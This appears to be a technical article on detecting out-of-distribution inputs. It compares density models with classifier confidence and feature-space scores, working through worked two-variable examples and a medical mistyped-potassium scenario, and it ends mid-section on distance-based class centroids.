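# Density models and classifiers as detectors of unusual inputs, and the problem of irrelevant variables

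## What density models and classifiers learn, and how each scores an input

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning concerned with identifying inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. It is needed because a predictive model returns an answer for any input. Suppose a model that predicts from laboratory values and vital signs whether a patient in intensive care will die receives a record with a serum potassium of 45 mmol/L. Healthy people have roughly 3.5 to 5, and no living person has 45, so someone most likely meant 4.5 and left out the decimal point. The model will still output a risk of death, so there needs to be a way to determine whether to warn the doctor who reads it. The warning can be based on a second model that has learned what patient records normally look like, or on the predictive model's own confidence or the activity of its inner layers.

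### Labels, inputs, and inputs within a class

Let x stand for the input, here a whole row of measurements, and y for the label, here "dies" or "survives". A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, and nothing more. Its output probabilities add up to one whether the row of measurements is commonplace or absurd. A density model learns p(x), the distribution of the inputs themselves: high where training records lie close together, low where there are few or none. It needs no labels. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), a separate density for each class, together with p(y), how common each class is. It then gets the label by Bayes' rule:

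p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all labels.

So a generative classifier also contains a density model, but dividing by p(x) discards that information. Suppose that half the training patients died, and that an ordinary record has density 0.09 among those who died and 0.01 among the survivors. Bayes' rule gives a 90% risk of death. If both densities were a trillion times smaller, as for a record that would never occur in either group, the risk would still be 90%.

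In *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, an early 1990s paper on fault detection in NASA's deep-space antennas, Smyth wrote that generative models are well suited to detecting data unlike their training data, while discriminative models have no built-in way to do it. He added that generative models can use data less efficiently, because they have to describe the inputs while discriminative models only have to find a boundary between classes. Generative models also typically perform poorly as the number of input variables grows if the sample size stays the same.

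### The density models

The simplest density model is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the variables spread and move together. Its log-density is a constant minus half of (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), the squared Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far x lies from the mean, relative to the data's spread. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of several Gaussians, so it can fit data that fall into clusters. Probabilistic PCA (principal component analysis) is a Gaussian that explains many correlated variables by a few hidden factors plus an equal amount of noise in every variable.

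The others are usually neural networks. An autoencoder compresses each input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and the rebuilt copy. This score is not a true density, because the size of the error need not correspond to a probability. Using it assumes that a network trained on normal data will rebuild normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that this assumption sometimes fails, since a perfect copy of a normal image has a large error if it is shifted by one pixel. A variational autoencoder puts probability distributions on the hidden code and on the rebuilt input. Its training maximizes a lower bound on log p(x), which can then be used in place of the density.

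An autoregressive model predicts each variable (in an image, each pixel value) from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities together, which gives an exact p(x). A normalizing flow also gives an exact value. It maps x through an invertible function f to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space at that point:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

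Here p_Z is the density of the simple distribution, and the determinant measures the stretching. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from inputs step by step. It yields a bound on the likelihood or, with more computation, an estimate. A detector can also use the denoising process directly. For example, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines several statistics of the path an input takes through that process.

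### Two proposals for a warning score

The density score, log p(x), has been used to detect unusual inputs since at least 1994. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop worried that nobody could show that a neural network would stay reliable in routine industrial use. He proposed fitting a density model to the network's training inputs and rejecting any new input whose density was too low, on the assumption that novel inputs are spread evenly over the input space. His example was a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (1994), Roberts and Tarassenko fitted a Gaussian mixture to "normal" medical signals and used it to detect epileptic seizures.

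Smyth's antenna system shows the benefit of adding a density model to a classifier. A neural network sorted the sensor data into normal operation and three known faults, while a Gaussian mixture supplied the probability that the data belonged to none of the four. During a test on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, the combined system classified some readings between the eighth and tenth minutes as "unknown". Engineers later found large transients of unknown origin in the recordings. A version without the mixture also detected something abnormal at that moment, but assigned it to one of the known faults. This single episode gives no error rate, but it shows that p(y|x) covers only the known classes and cannot assign any probability to "none of these". Smyth also tried the density model alone, and it was much worse at telling the known states apart. A density model can detect only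 changes that affect its inputs, and Smyth's mixture used just two of the twelve input features, the two that seemed most sensitive to changes in the system.

More than twenty years later, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed doing without the second model. Their paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, uses the classifier's largest label probability as the score and treats a low value as a warning. A neural classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that the largest probability is a poor direct measure of confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But real digits tended to score even higher,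 and a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about nine times in ten. The method depends on this ordering, so it can work even when the probabilities themselves are badly off.

Later work added scores from deeper inside the classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides detection methods into logit-based ones, which use scores such as the largest probability, and feature-based ones. The best-known feature-based method fits a Gaussian to each class's activations in the last layer before the logits, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new input to the nearest class. The method uses the mathematics of a density model, but applies it to the classifier's internal representation of the input, so anything the network discarded before that layer cannot affect the distance.

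### From a score to an alarm

A score becomes a detector when someone picks a threshold. Suppose a density model scores eight records by −log p(x), so a higher score means a more unusual record. Four of the eight are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data.

| Score | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | OOD | OOD | OOD | normal | normal | OOD | normal | normal |

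A threshold of 5.5 catches three of the four OOD records with no false alarms. A threshold of 2.5 catches all four but also flags two normal records. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random normal one. The table holds 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The OOD records at 9, 7 and 6 each outrank all four normal records, which makes 12 pairs, and the one at 3 outranks two normal records, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means the detector usually scores the normal input in a pair as the more unusual one.

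The false-positive rate at 95% detection is a harsher test. It is the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. With four OOD records, the detector has to catch all four, so the threshold must drop below 3. Two of the four normal records score above that threshold, which makes the rate 50%, mostly because of the one low-scoring OOD record.

Papers differ on which class they call "positive", and the meaning of this metric depends on that choice. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts OOD inputs as positives, as above. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) counts normal inputs as positives. It sets the threshold so that 95% of normal images pass, then reports the share of OOD images that also pass. On the eight records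 that share is 25%, because only the OOD record at 3 passes. The AUROC is 0.875 under either choice, because swapping the two classes and reversing the sign of every score leaves each pairwise comparison unchanged.

Two papers can report similar false-positive rates that measure different errors. For the largest-probability score on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Liang and colleagues report a rate of 34.7% with one of their networks and one set of OOD images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich report 34.9% as an average over several sets. The first figure is the share of OOD images accepted as ordinary, and the second is the share of ordinary images flagged as OOD, so the second result does not replicate the first. For a hospital, the natural positive is the unusual record, so a false positive is a needless warning.

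Neither metric reflects how rare OOD records are. If ten records in a thousand are OOD, a detector that catches all ten at a false-positive rate of 50% also raises 495 false alarms. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. This area depends on how common the positives are, so it changes with the mix of the test set and with which class is treated as positive.

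### What counts as unusual

The table simply labels four records OOD. In practice, researchers use "outlier", "anomaly" and "out-of-distribution" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) uses horses to distinguish the first two. If horses are the normal class, a Falabella (a very small breed) is an outlier because it is a rare draw from the normal distribution, while a zebra is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. "Out-of-distribution" means much the same as "anomaly", though image researchers often reserve it for inputs that belong to none of the training classes.

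A true potassium of 8 in a patient with kidney failure is an outlier, and that patient may need the prediction more than anyone. The mistyped 45 is out-of-distribution if the training records contained no such errors, but if a few of them did, it is strictly an outlier too. A density score depends only on the values in the record, not on where they came from, so it can be low for both patients.

OOD inputs are called near-OOD if they resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly do not, but there is no agreed line between the two. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and then tested it on other kinds of text. Using the network's confidence to distinguish tweets from newspaper text gave an AUROC of 0.80. For blog posts, which read more like newspaper prose, the AUROC was 0.61, not far above guessing. Zadorozhny, Thoral and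 colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, consider near-OOD patients both more difficult and more relevant for hospitals.

The last distinction is between covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the labels keep their meaning, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives a cartoon of a dog, or a hospital admits older patients than before. Under semantic shift, a new class appears, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an aeroplane. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a change in the classes also changes the inputs, so p(x) changes in both cases. However, a good classifier should recognise the cartoon dog and refuse to label the aeroplane. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that detectors at the time relied too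 heavily on covariate shift and could easily reject familiar classes in an unfamiliar style.

This division comes mostly from image classification and doesn't fit patient outcomes well. A new disease adds no third label to "dies" and "survives", so it is not a semantic shift in the usual sense. It may not be a covariate shift either under the stricter definition in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which requires p(y|x) to stay the same, because the new patients may have a different risk of death at the same oxygen level and heart rate. When their measurements look ordinary, p(x) is high and the classifier may well be confident, in which case neither kind of score gives a warning.

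## A two-variable example: normal in one variable, extreme in the other

The two kinds of score can disagree completely about the same input. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. The paper uses it to explain a difficulty for detectors like its own, which measures how far an input lies from the known classes in a network's feature space.

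Each input has two independent variables, x₁ and x₂, that both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is +1 if x₁ is positive and −1 if it is negative, except that noise occasionally flips it. The label does not depend on x₂. After training, the model receives the input (1, 1000). The first value is ordinary for x₁, but the second is 1000 standard deviations from the mean of x₂. In a training set of 100,000 records, the most extreme value of x₂ would typically be about 4.4.

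### The two answers

Suppose the noise flips 5% of labels. The best possible classifier predicts the sign of x₁ and is right 95% of the time, so it gives the label +1 a probability of 95% whenever x₁ is positive, including at both (1, 0) and (1, 1000).

The log-density of two independent standard normal variables is

log p(x) = −log(2π) − (x₁² + x₂²)/2.

The constant log(2π) is about 1.84. Each squared variable averages 1 in the training data, so the average log-density is −1.84 − 1, or about −2.84 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). At (1, 1000), the log-density is −1.84 − 1,000,001/2, or about −500,002 nats. Changing x₂ from 0 to 1000 lowers the log-density by exactly 500,000 nats, which divides the density by a number with more than 217,000 digits.

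A much smaller value of x₂ would also be flagged. In this distribution, the share of ordinary inputs with a log-density below −1.84 − t is e^(−t). The threshold that flags 1% of ordinary inputs is therefore −6.44, and an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 falls below it.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability of +1 | Log-density, in nats | Flagged by density? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 95% | −2.34 | no |
| (1, 3) | 95% | −6.84 | yes |
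| (1, 1000) | 95% | −500,002.34 | yes |
| (1000, 1) | 95% | −500,002.34 | yes |

A confidence score can miss extreme values in relevant variables too. In the last row, the extreme value is in x₁, the variable that determines the label, but the classifier's output does not change because only the sign of x₁ matters. The ideal classifier is 95% confident in one label or the other for every input in this problem. A detector that thresholds this confidence must therefore flag everything or nothing, and its AUROC is 0.5 against any set of unusual inputs.

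### The argument, premise by premise

The reason the confidence score misses x₂ = 1000 can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Once x₁ is known, x₂ adds no information about the label: p(y|x₁, x₂) = p(y|x₁).
2. The classifier outputs exactly p(y|x).
3. The warning score depends on p(y|x) and on nothing else.
4. Therefore, for a given x₁, the score is the same at every value of x₂.

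The density score does not lead to this conclusion because p(x) always equals p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁), and the second factor describes x₂ whether or not x₂ is related to the label. In this example, the logarithm of that factor is −0.92 − x₂²/2, which accounts for almost all of the −500,002. The result does not depend on knowing the density exactly. If a fitted Gaussian overestimated the standard deviation of x₂ by 2%, the score would be about −480,600 and the input would still look extremely unusual.

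The ideal rule outputs exactly p(y|x). A trained network approximates that rule where it has training data, but the data barely constrain its output at x₂ = 1000. A second rule could match the ideal one except that it predicts the opposite label whenever x₂ exceeds 10. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so the second rule's error rate is higher by less than 10⁻²³. No training set anyone could collect would distinguish the two. van Amersfoort and colleagues similarly write that the best decision rule on the training data gives no information about behaviour outside the distribution. A real network's confidence at (1, 1000) could rise, fall or stay the same.

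*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) calls a discriminative classifier's output on such inputs arbitrary, and concludes that neither the output nor the learned features can in principle reveal whether an input is in-distribution. The two-variable example supports only a weaker claim about the features. Training gives a network no reason to keep x₂ in its inner layers, but a layer could still pass it through unchanged. The features of (1, 1000) would then lie far from those of every training record, and a feature-space distance would detect the input.

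### Scores that use more than the label probabilities

The premise that the score depends only on p(y|x) holds for the largest label probability and for the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels, but not for every score computed from a classifier's output. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score called the negative energy, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. A low value suggests that the input is unusual. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a largest probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. The negative energies were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

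Logits can hold this extra information because adding the same number to all of them leaves the label probabilities unchanged. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses this freedom to make a classifier also serve as a density model. In the two-variable example, an ideal classifier could have the logits log 0.95 and log 0.05. Their exponentials add up to 1, so the negative energy is 0 for every input and cannot distinguish unusual inputs from normal ones. Adding log p(x) to both logits keeps the label probabilities at 95% and 5% but changes the negative energy to log p(x), which is −500,002 at (1, 1000).

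Both versions are ideal classifiers, and both have the same standard training loss, because that loss depends only on the label probabilities. This is a problem for the claim by Liu and colleagues that energy is "theoretically aligned" with the density of the inputs. They argue that training lowers the energy of in-distribution data, and it may well do so in practice, but the loss does not depend on whether the energy follows the density or is constant. The case for the energy score therefore has to come from experiments, and their results are mixed. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, six sets of OOD images, and a threshold that let 95% of ordinary images pass, the energy score cut the average share of OOD images that also passed from 51% to 33%, but it raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919.

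Feature-space distances also fall outside the premise, but they can't detect an unusual x₂ if the classifier's features have discarded it. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) describes an extreme case, in which an image classifier solves its task perfectly using only the first pixel and keeps no other information in its features. The classifier will be confident about any set of images whose first pixels have the right statistics, whatever the rest of each image contains, whereas a density model of the images has to account for every pixel.

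A theorem states the conditions under which this loss of information is complete. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, consider an input made of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and a task whose answer x₁ settles completely. This matches the two-variable example without the random flips. They look for an internal representation z that keeps everything the task needs and as little else as possible. Formally, z minimizes

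I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how much the task counts against compression. They prove that any such z has I(x₂; z) = 0. It contains no trace of x₂, so no distance computed from z can depend on x₂ either. The theorem applies to a perfectly compressed representation, and an actual network may fall short of that and keep some of x₂ by accident.

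Yang, Yu and Desell use the theorem to criticize detectors trained without labels, which is the reverse of the case here. Such a detector learns a substitute task, and if that task is unrelated to the labels, the detector can discard what the labels depend on. In their example, the features of a network trained on faces without labels did not respond strongly to the eyebrows or mouth, so the network was poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar facial expressions. An ideal density model avoids this problem because its task is to describe the whole input, so no part of the input is independent of the task.

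### What cancels in Bayes' rule

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) points out that a generative classifier, unlike a discriminative one, cannot discard any information in the input. The density it assigns therefore reflects an extreme x₂, but its label probabilities do not, because the division in Bayes' rule removes x₂ from them, just as it removed the trillionfold drop in density from the patient's 90% risk of death.

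In the example, the two classes are equally common and x₂ has the same distribution in both, so p(x|y) = p(x₁|y) p(x₂). At x₁ = 1, the density p(x₁|y) is 0.460 for the class +1 and 0.024 for the class −1. Bayes' rule gives

p(y=+1|x) = 0.5 × 0.460 × p(x₂) / [0.5 × 0.460 × p(x₂) + 0.5 × 0.024 × p(x₂)].

The factor p(x₂) appears in every term. It is 0.40 when x₂ is 0 and about 2 × 10⁻²¹⁷¹⁴⁸ when x₂ is 1000, but it cancels in both cases, leaving 0.460/0.484, or 95%. The expression in square brackets is p(x), and its logarithm at (1, 1000) is the same −500,002 as before. Using a generative classifier as a detector requires reading off p(x) before the division. It makes no difference whether p(x) comes from a generative classifier or from a density model trained without labels.

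*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that a generative classifier should give more weight to features that are consistently correlated with the label. In the two-variable example, the ideal weight for x₂ is zero.

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, derive a similar cancellation for Gaussian classes with different means μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. Every class's log-density contains the same quadratic term, −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which makes the density fall off far from the data, so the term cancels in Bayes' rule. The remaining terms are linear in x, and the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier.

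Their result can be applied to a slightly different two-variable problem. Let the classes be equally common round Gaussian clouds centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Then

p(y=+1|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x₁)).

Again x₂ has no effect, so the probability is 88% at both (1, 0) and (1, 1000). But unlike the classifier with constant noise, this one makes more confident predictions as x₁ becomes more extreme. At (1000, 0) it gives one label a probability of nearly 100%, although no training record is nearby. At (0, 0), halfway between the two clouds and surrounded by training records, it gives each label 50%. A detector based on the largest probability would therefore rate (0, 0) as the most suspicious input possible and (1000, 0) as one of the safest. Li and colleagues describe this as confusing uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about whether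 the input is in-distribution.

For this reason Lee and colleagues score inputs by their Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's feature space instead of by the label probabilities. The distance keeps the squared term that cancels out of the label probabilities under Bayes' rule.

The cancellation is exact only when the model has learned the same distribution of x₂ for both classes. In the original example, with 10,000 training records per class, the estimated mean of x₂ in each class would typically be off by about 0.01. Suppose the estimates are −0.01 for class +1 and 0.01 for class −1, and everything else is correct. The error then shifts the log-odds toward −1 by 0.02 × x₂. This is negligible for ordinary values of x₂, but at x₂ = 1000 it is 20 nats, enough to switch the classifier from 95% confidence in +1 to more than 99.9999% confidence in −1. A fitted generative classifier can therefore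 respond to an extreme x₂ by becoming almost certain of the wrong label, so its confidence still doesn't show that the input is unusual. The same estimation errors change the log-density by only about 10 nats out of 500,000.

The joint density p(x, y), which also takes the label into account, behaves almost exactly like p(x). Its logarithm is log p(x) + log p(y|x). At (1, 1000) the first term is about −500,002, while the second is −0.05 for label +1 and −3.0 for label −1. Fetaya and colleagues found the same imbalance in images. With ten classes, a model can assign 99.999% probability to the right class if the image is about a million times as likely under that class as under each of the others. This is a difference of about 14 nats, while the log-likelihood of an image runs into the thousands. When they paired test images with the most plausible wrong label, the joint density did not mark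 the pairs as outliers.

Almost all of a density score depends on how the input looks rather than on its label, and this imbalance also affects training. When a model is trained to maximize the joint likelihood, getting the labels right improves the result only slightly, since ignoring them completely lowers the log-likelihood by at most the logarithm of the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, a normalizing flow that Fetaya and colleagues trained this way classified only 56.8% of images correctly. Adding a separate classification loss raised the figure to 83.2% but slightly reduced the likelihood.

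### Two readings of the same numbers

Van Amersfoort and colleagues give two answers to whether a detector should flag (1, 1000), depending on what the variables represent. If x₁ and x₂ are medical data, a highly abnormal x₂ is presumably notable and should be detected. If x₂ is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the model is presumably right to ignore it, however abnormal it is.

The training table has the same numbers and labels in both cases, so p(x) and p(y|x) are also the same. A learning algorithm that receives only this table must produce the same detector for the hospital and for the planet, and that detector will be wrong for one of them. In the paper's words, "The data does not define what could be given as the input".

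The classifier's 95% may also be easier to justify for the planet than for a medical measurement. The training data show that x₂ makes no difference to the label between roughly −4.4 and 4.4, and they contain nothing beyond that range. Extending the pattern to 1000 is reasonable for the planet's temperature, because nobody knows of any way it could affect the label. It may not be reasonable for a medical measurement. For example, a potassium level of 8 can stop the heart, even though differences within the healthy range may do little to predict who survives.

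For an input like (1, 1000), van Amersfoort and colleagues think it "seems natural" to prefer the kind of decision a generative model would make, which takes the abnormal x₂ into account. They also point out that making a network sensitive to every change in its input can make accurate classification harder, because the network then has to represent changes that have no bearing on the label. If people know in advance that some change should not matter, they can build that knowledge into the model. Van Amersfoort and colleagues do this by using convolutional networks, whose design reflects the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves to another part of the image.

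## Why trained classifiers miss unusual inputs

The ideal classifier gives the same answer at every value of x₂. A trained network only approximates it, and can miss an unusual x₂ in two ways. It may ignore x₂ so completely that (1, 0) and (1, 1000) produce the same activity in its inner layers. Or it may keep a slight dependence on x₂ that doesn't affect its answers on ordinary inputs but dominates them when x₂ is 1000.

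### Different inputs with the same features

A trained classifier can miss an unusual input because it gives that input the same internal features as its training data, an effect van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. Training does not reward a network for preserving differences between inputs with the same label, and ignoring those differences can improve accuracy. Feature collapse makes both feature-space distances and confidence scores fail as detectors, because the network computes its logits from the same features.

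Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, on only the airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10's ten classes. It reached 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Using the Mahalanobis distance in feature space to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In another test, a smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

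*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem about discarded variables to properties that never vary in the training data. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help predict which disease it shows, so a perfectly compressed representation omits that fact. The paper reports that models trained on medical images had a false-positive rate of 53% at the 95% threshold when the OOD images were handwritten digits, which people can easily tell apart from medical scans.

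The paper calls this loss inevitable, but judging by its own figures, real networks seem to stop short of perfect compression. A detector with no information would have a rate of about 95%. One network in the study was trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and then trained further on images from a single domain. Its rate was 38.9% for images from other domains and 61.8% for new classes within the same domain, so it had evidently kept some information about the domain.

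### What a weight of 0.01 can do

The opposite problem arises when a network keeps a little of x₂. Take the two Gaussian clouds again, for which the ideal probability of +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−2x₁)). The 2x₁ in the exponent is the difference between the two classes' logits, which serves as a single logit here. Suppose training leaves a small weight on x₂, so that the logit becomes

2x₁ + 0.01x₂.

Among ordinary inputs, x₂ rarely goes beyond 3, so the x₂ term adds at most about 0.03 to the logit and moves the probability by less than one percentage point. At x₂ = 1000, the same term adds 10 to the logit.

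| Input (x₁, x₂) | Ideal prediction | Logit with the leftover weight | Resulting prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50% each | 0 | 50% each |
| (0, 1000) | 50% each | 10 | 99.995% for +1 |
| (1, 1000) | 88% for +1 | 12 | 99.9994% for +1 |
| (−1, 1000) | 88% for −1 | 8 | 99.97% for +1 |
| (−1, 200) | 88% for −1 | 0 | 50% each |

In the second row, x₁ gives no reason to prefer either label, but the irrelevant variable pushes the confidence to 0.99995. In the fourth row, it also reverses the prediction. If every unusual input has x₂ = 1000 and an ordinary x₁, a detector that treats low confidence as a warning has an AUROC below 0.01, whereas the ideal classifier would give 0.5, the same as guessing. The last row shows that a leftover weight can also cause a correct warning if its contribution happens to cancel that of x₁.

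In a training set of 90,000 records, chance alone can produce a weight of about 0.01, because x₂ will never be perfectly uncorrelated with the label in a finite sample. The weight raises the average loss by only about six millionths of a nat per record, so training does little to remove it. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of each weight to the loss, can set the weight to exactly zero. That removes the false confidence, but the classifier then ignores x₂ and still gives no warning when x₂ is unusual.

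Real errors are usually less extreme than 1000 standard deviations. If potassium has a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6 mmol/L, the mistyped 45 is 68 standard deviations too high. A leftover weight of 0.01 would add 0.68 to the logit and raise the predicted risk of death from 50% to 66%, which would be wrong but would not look strange to a doctor.

### ReLU networks far from their training data

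Most image networks behave like the linear classifier once the input is far enough away, even though a deep network has no single weight for x₂. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units receive positive inputs, the network reduces to one linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where f(x) lists the logits and V has a row for each class. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a.

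*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input is scaled up in nearly any direction. The network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input x multiplied by a growing number α eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing. The probability of one class therefore goes to 1 as α goes to infinity.

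The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical rows in V, because the gap between their scores would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate this assumption. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie, and it doesn't specify how far away the input has to be. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Laboratory values have physical limits too, but a mistyped value can exceed them.

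Rescaling the probabilities afterwards doesn't help. Liang and colleagues' detector, for example, divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, but a gap between logits that grows without limit will still grow without limit after the division.

This behaviour comes from the type of network, and Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function (RBF) networks avoid it. In an RBF network, every logit is a weighted sum of terms e^(−γr²), where r is the distance from the input to a training point and γ sets how quickly that point's influence fades. Far from all training points, every term is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. For example, their bound implies that with two classes, γ = 1 and a total weight difference of at most 10 between the classes, any input more than 2.5 units from every training point gets probabilities within one percentage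 point of 50%.

One proposed method for images trains an ordinary network to be unsure about noise. Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, half are random, and all are smoothed. Penalizing confidence on these images alone was not enough, because the network could still be confident about slightly altered noise. The method therefore searches around each noise image for the version that makes the network most confident, and penalizes the network's confidence on that version. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of images, with little change in accuracy.

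### Whether several networks do better than one

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extend the argument to a case closer to the input (1, 1000), where one variable increases and the rest stay fixed. They also ask whether a set of networks would detect such inputs better. The set can be an ensemble of networks trained separately from different starting points. It can also come from one network that makes several predictions with different units randomly switched off each time, a method called Monte Carlo dropout.

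Ulmer and Cinà consider four measures of uncertainty. The first two are the largest label probability and the entropy, both computed from the average prediction. The third is the variance of each class's probability across the networks. The fourth is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high when the networks are individually confident but disagree. They prove that all four measures approach fixed values as the variable goes to infinity, so an input a million standard deviations away gets practically the same score as one twice as far.

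The theorem requires every entry of V to be non-zero in the region where the input ends up, for every network in the set. To show that a single network puts all its probability on one class, Ulmer and Cinà also assume that no two classes have the same weight for the growing variable. The non-zero condition can fail where a boundary between two predicted classes runs parallel to an axis. In their illustration, with data shaped like two interlocking crescents, about 6% of the plotted points had a V with at least one zero. The condition also fails if a network does not use the variable, but then the logits do not change with it, so there is still no warning. They leave open the cases of discrete variables and of networks built from GELUs, which are smooth alternatives to ReLUs that are common in language models.

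A fixed value can still be high. Suppose an ensemble has two members, one with a leftover weight of 0.01 on x₂ and the other with −0.01. At (0, 1000), the first assigns 99.995% probability to +1 and the second assigns the same probability to −1. The average is 50% and the mutual information is close to its maximum, so the ensemble clearly flags the input as unusual. If both weights are 0.01, the members agree and the input isn't flagged. The theorem therefore shows that an ensemble's uncertainty far from the data depends on whether its members happen to extrapolate differently, not that ensembles fail.

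Networks trained on the same records share the same chance correlations, so they are more likely to agree. On the crescents, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that their ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, because its members had all learned nearly the same diagonal line. In Ulmer and Cinà's plots, an ordinary ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout both had large areas of constant uncertainty, which fits the overconfidence Ulmer and others had already observed on patient records. This pattern was less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ.

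More data can make the problem worse. Li and colleagues point out that ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. This uncertainty shrinks everywhere as the training set grows, but unusual inputs remain as unusual as before. With 90,000 records, the weight on x₂ is uncertain by about 0.01, which makes the logit at x₂ = 1000 uncertain by about 10. The logit's uncertainty falls to about 1 with nine million records and about 0.1 with 900 million, so the members of an ensemble would give nearly the same logit for that input.

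Li and colleagues showed this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used the features of an existing network and estimated a probability distribution over the weights of a final layer. With more training data, that distribution narrowed and detection of unusual inputs got worse, until it was close to a single network's performance. Their argument applies to uncertainty about the labels. It leaves open whether ensembles are useful in practice when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine.

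### Distances to class centres, and the gradient penalty

In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to build a classifier that would be uncertain far from its training data. They revived the RBF idea but measured distance in a network's feature space instead of between raw inputs. Each class c has a centre, or centroid, e_c, which is a running average of the features of its training examples. The score for a class is

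K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

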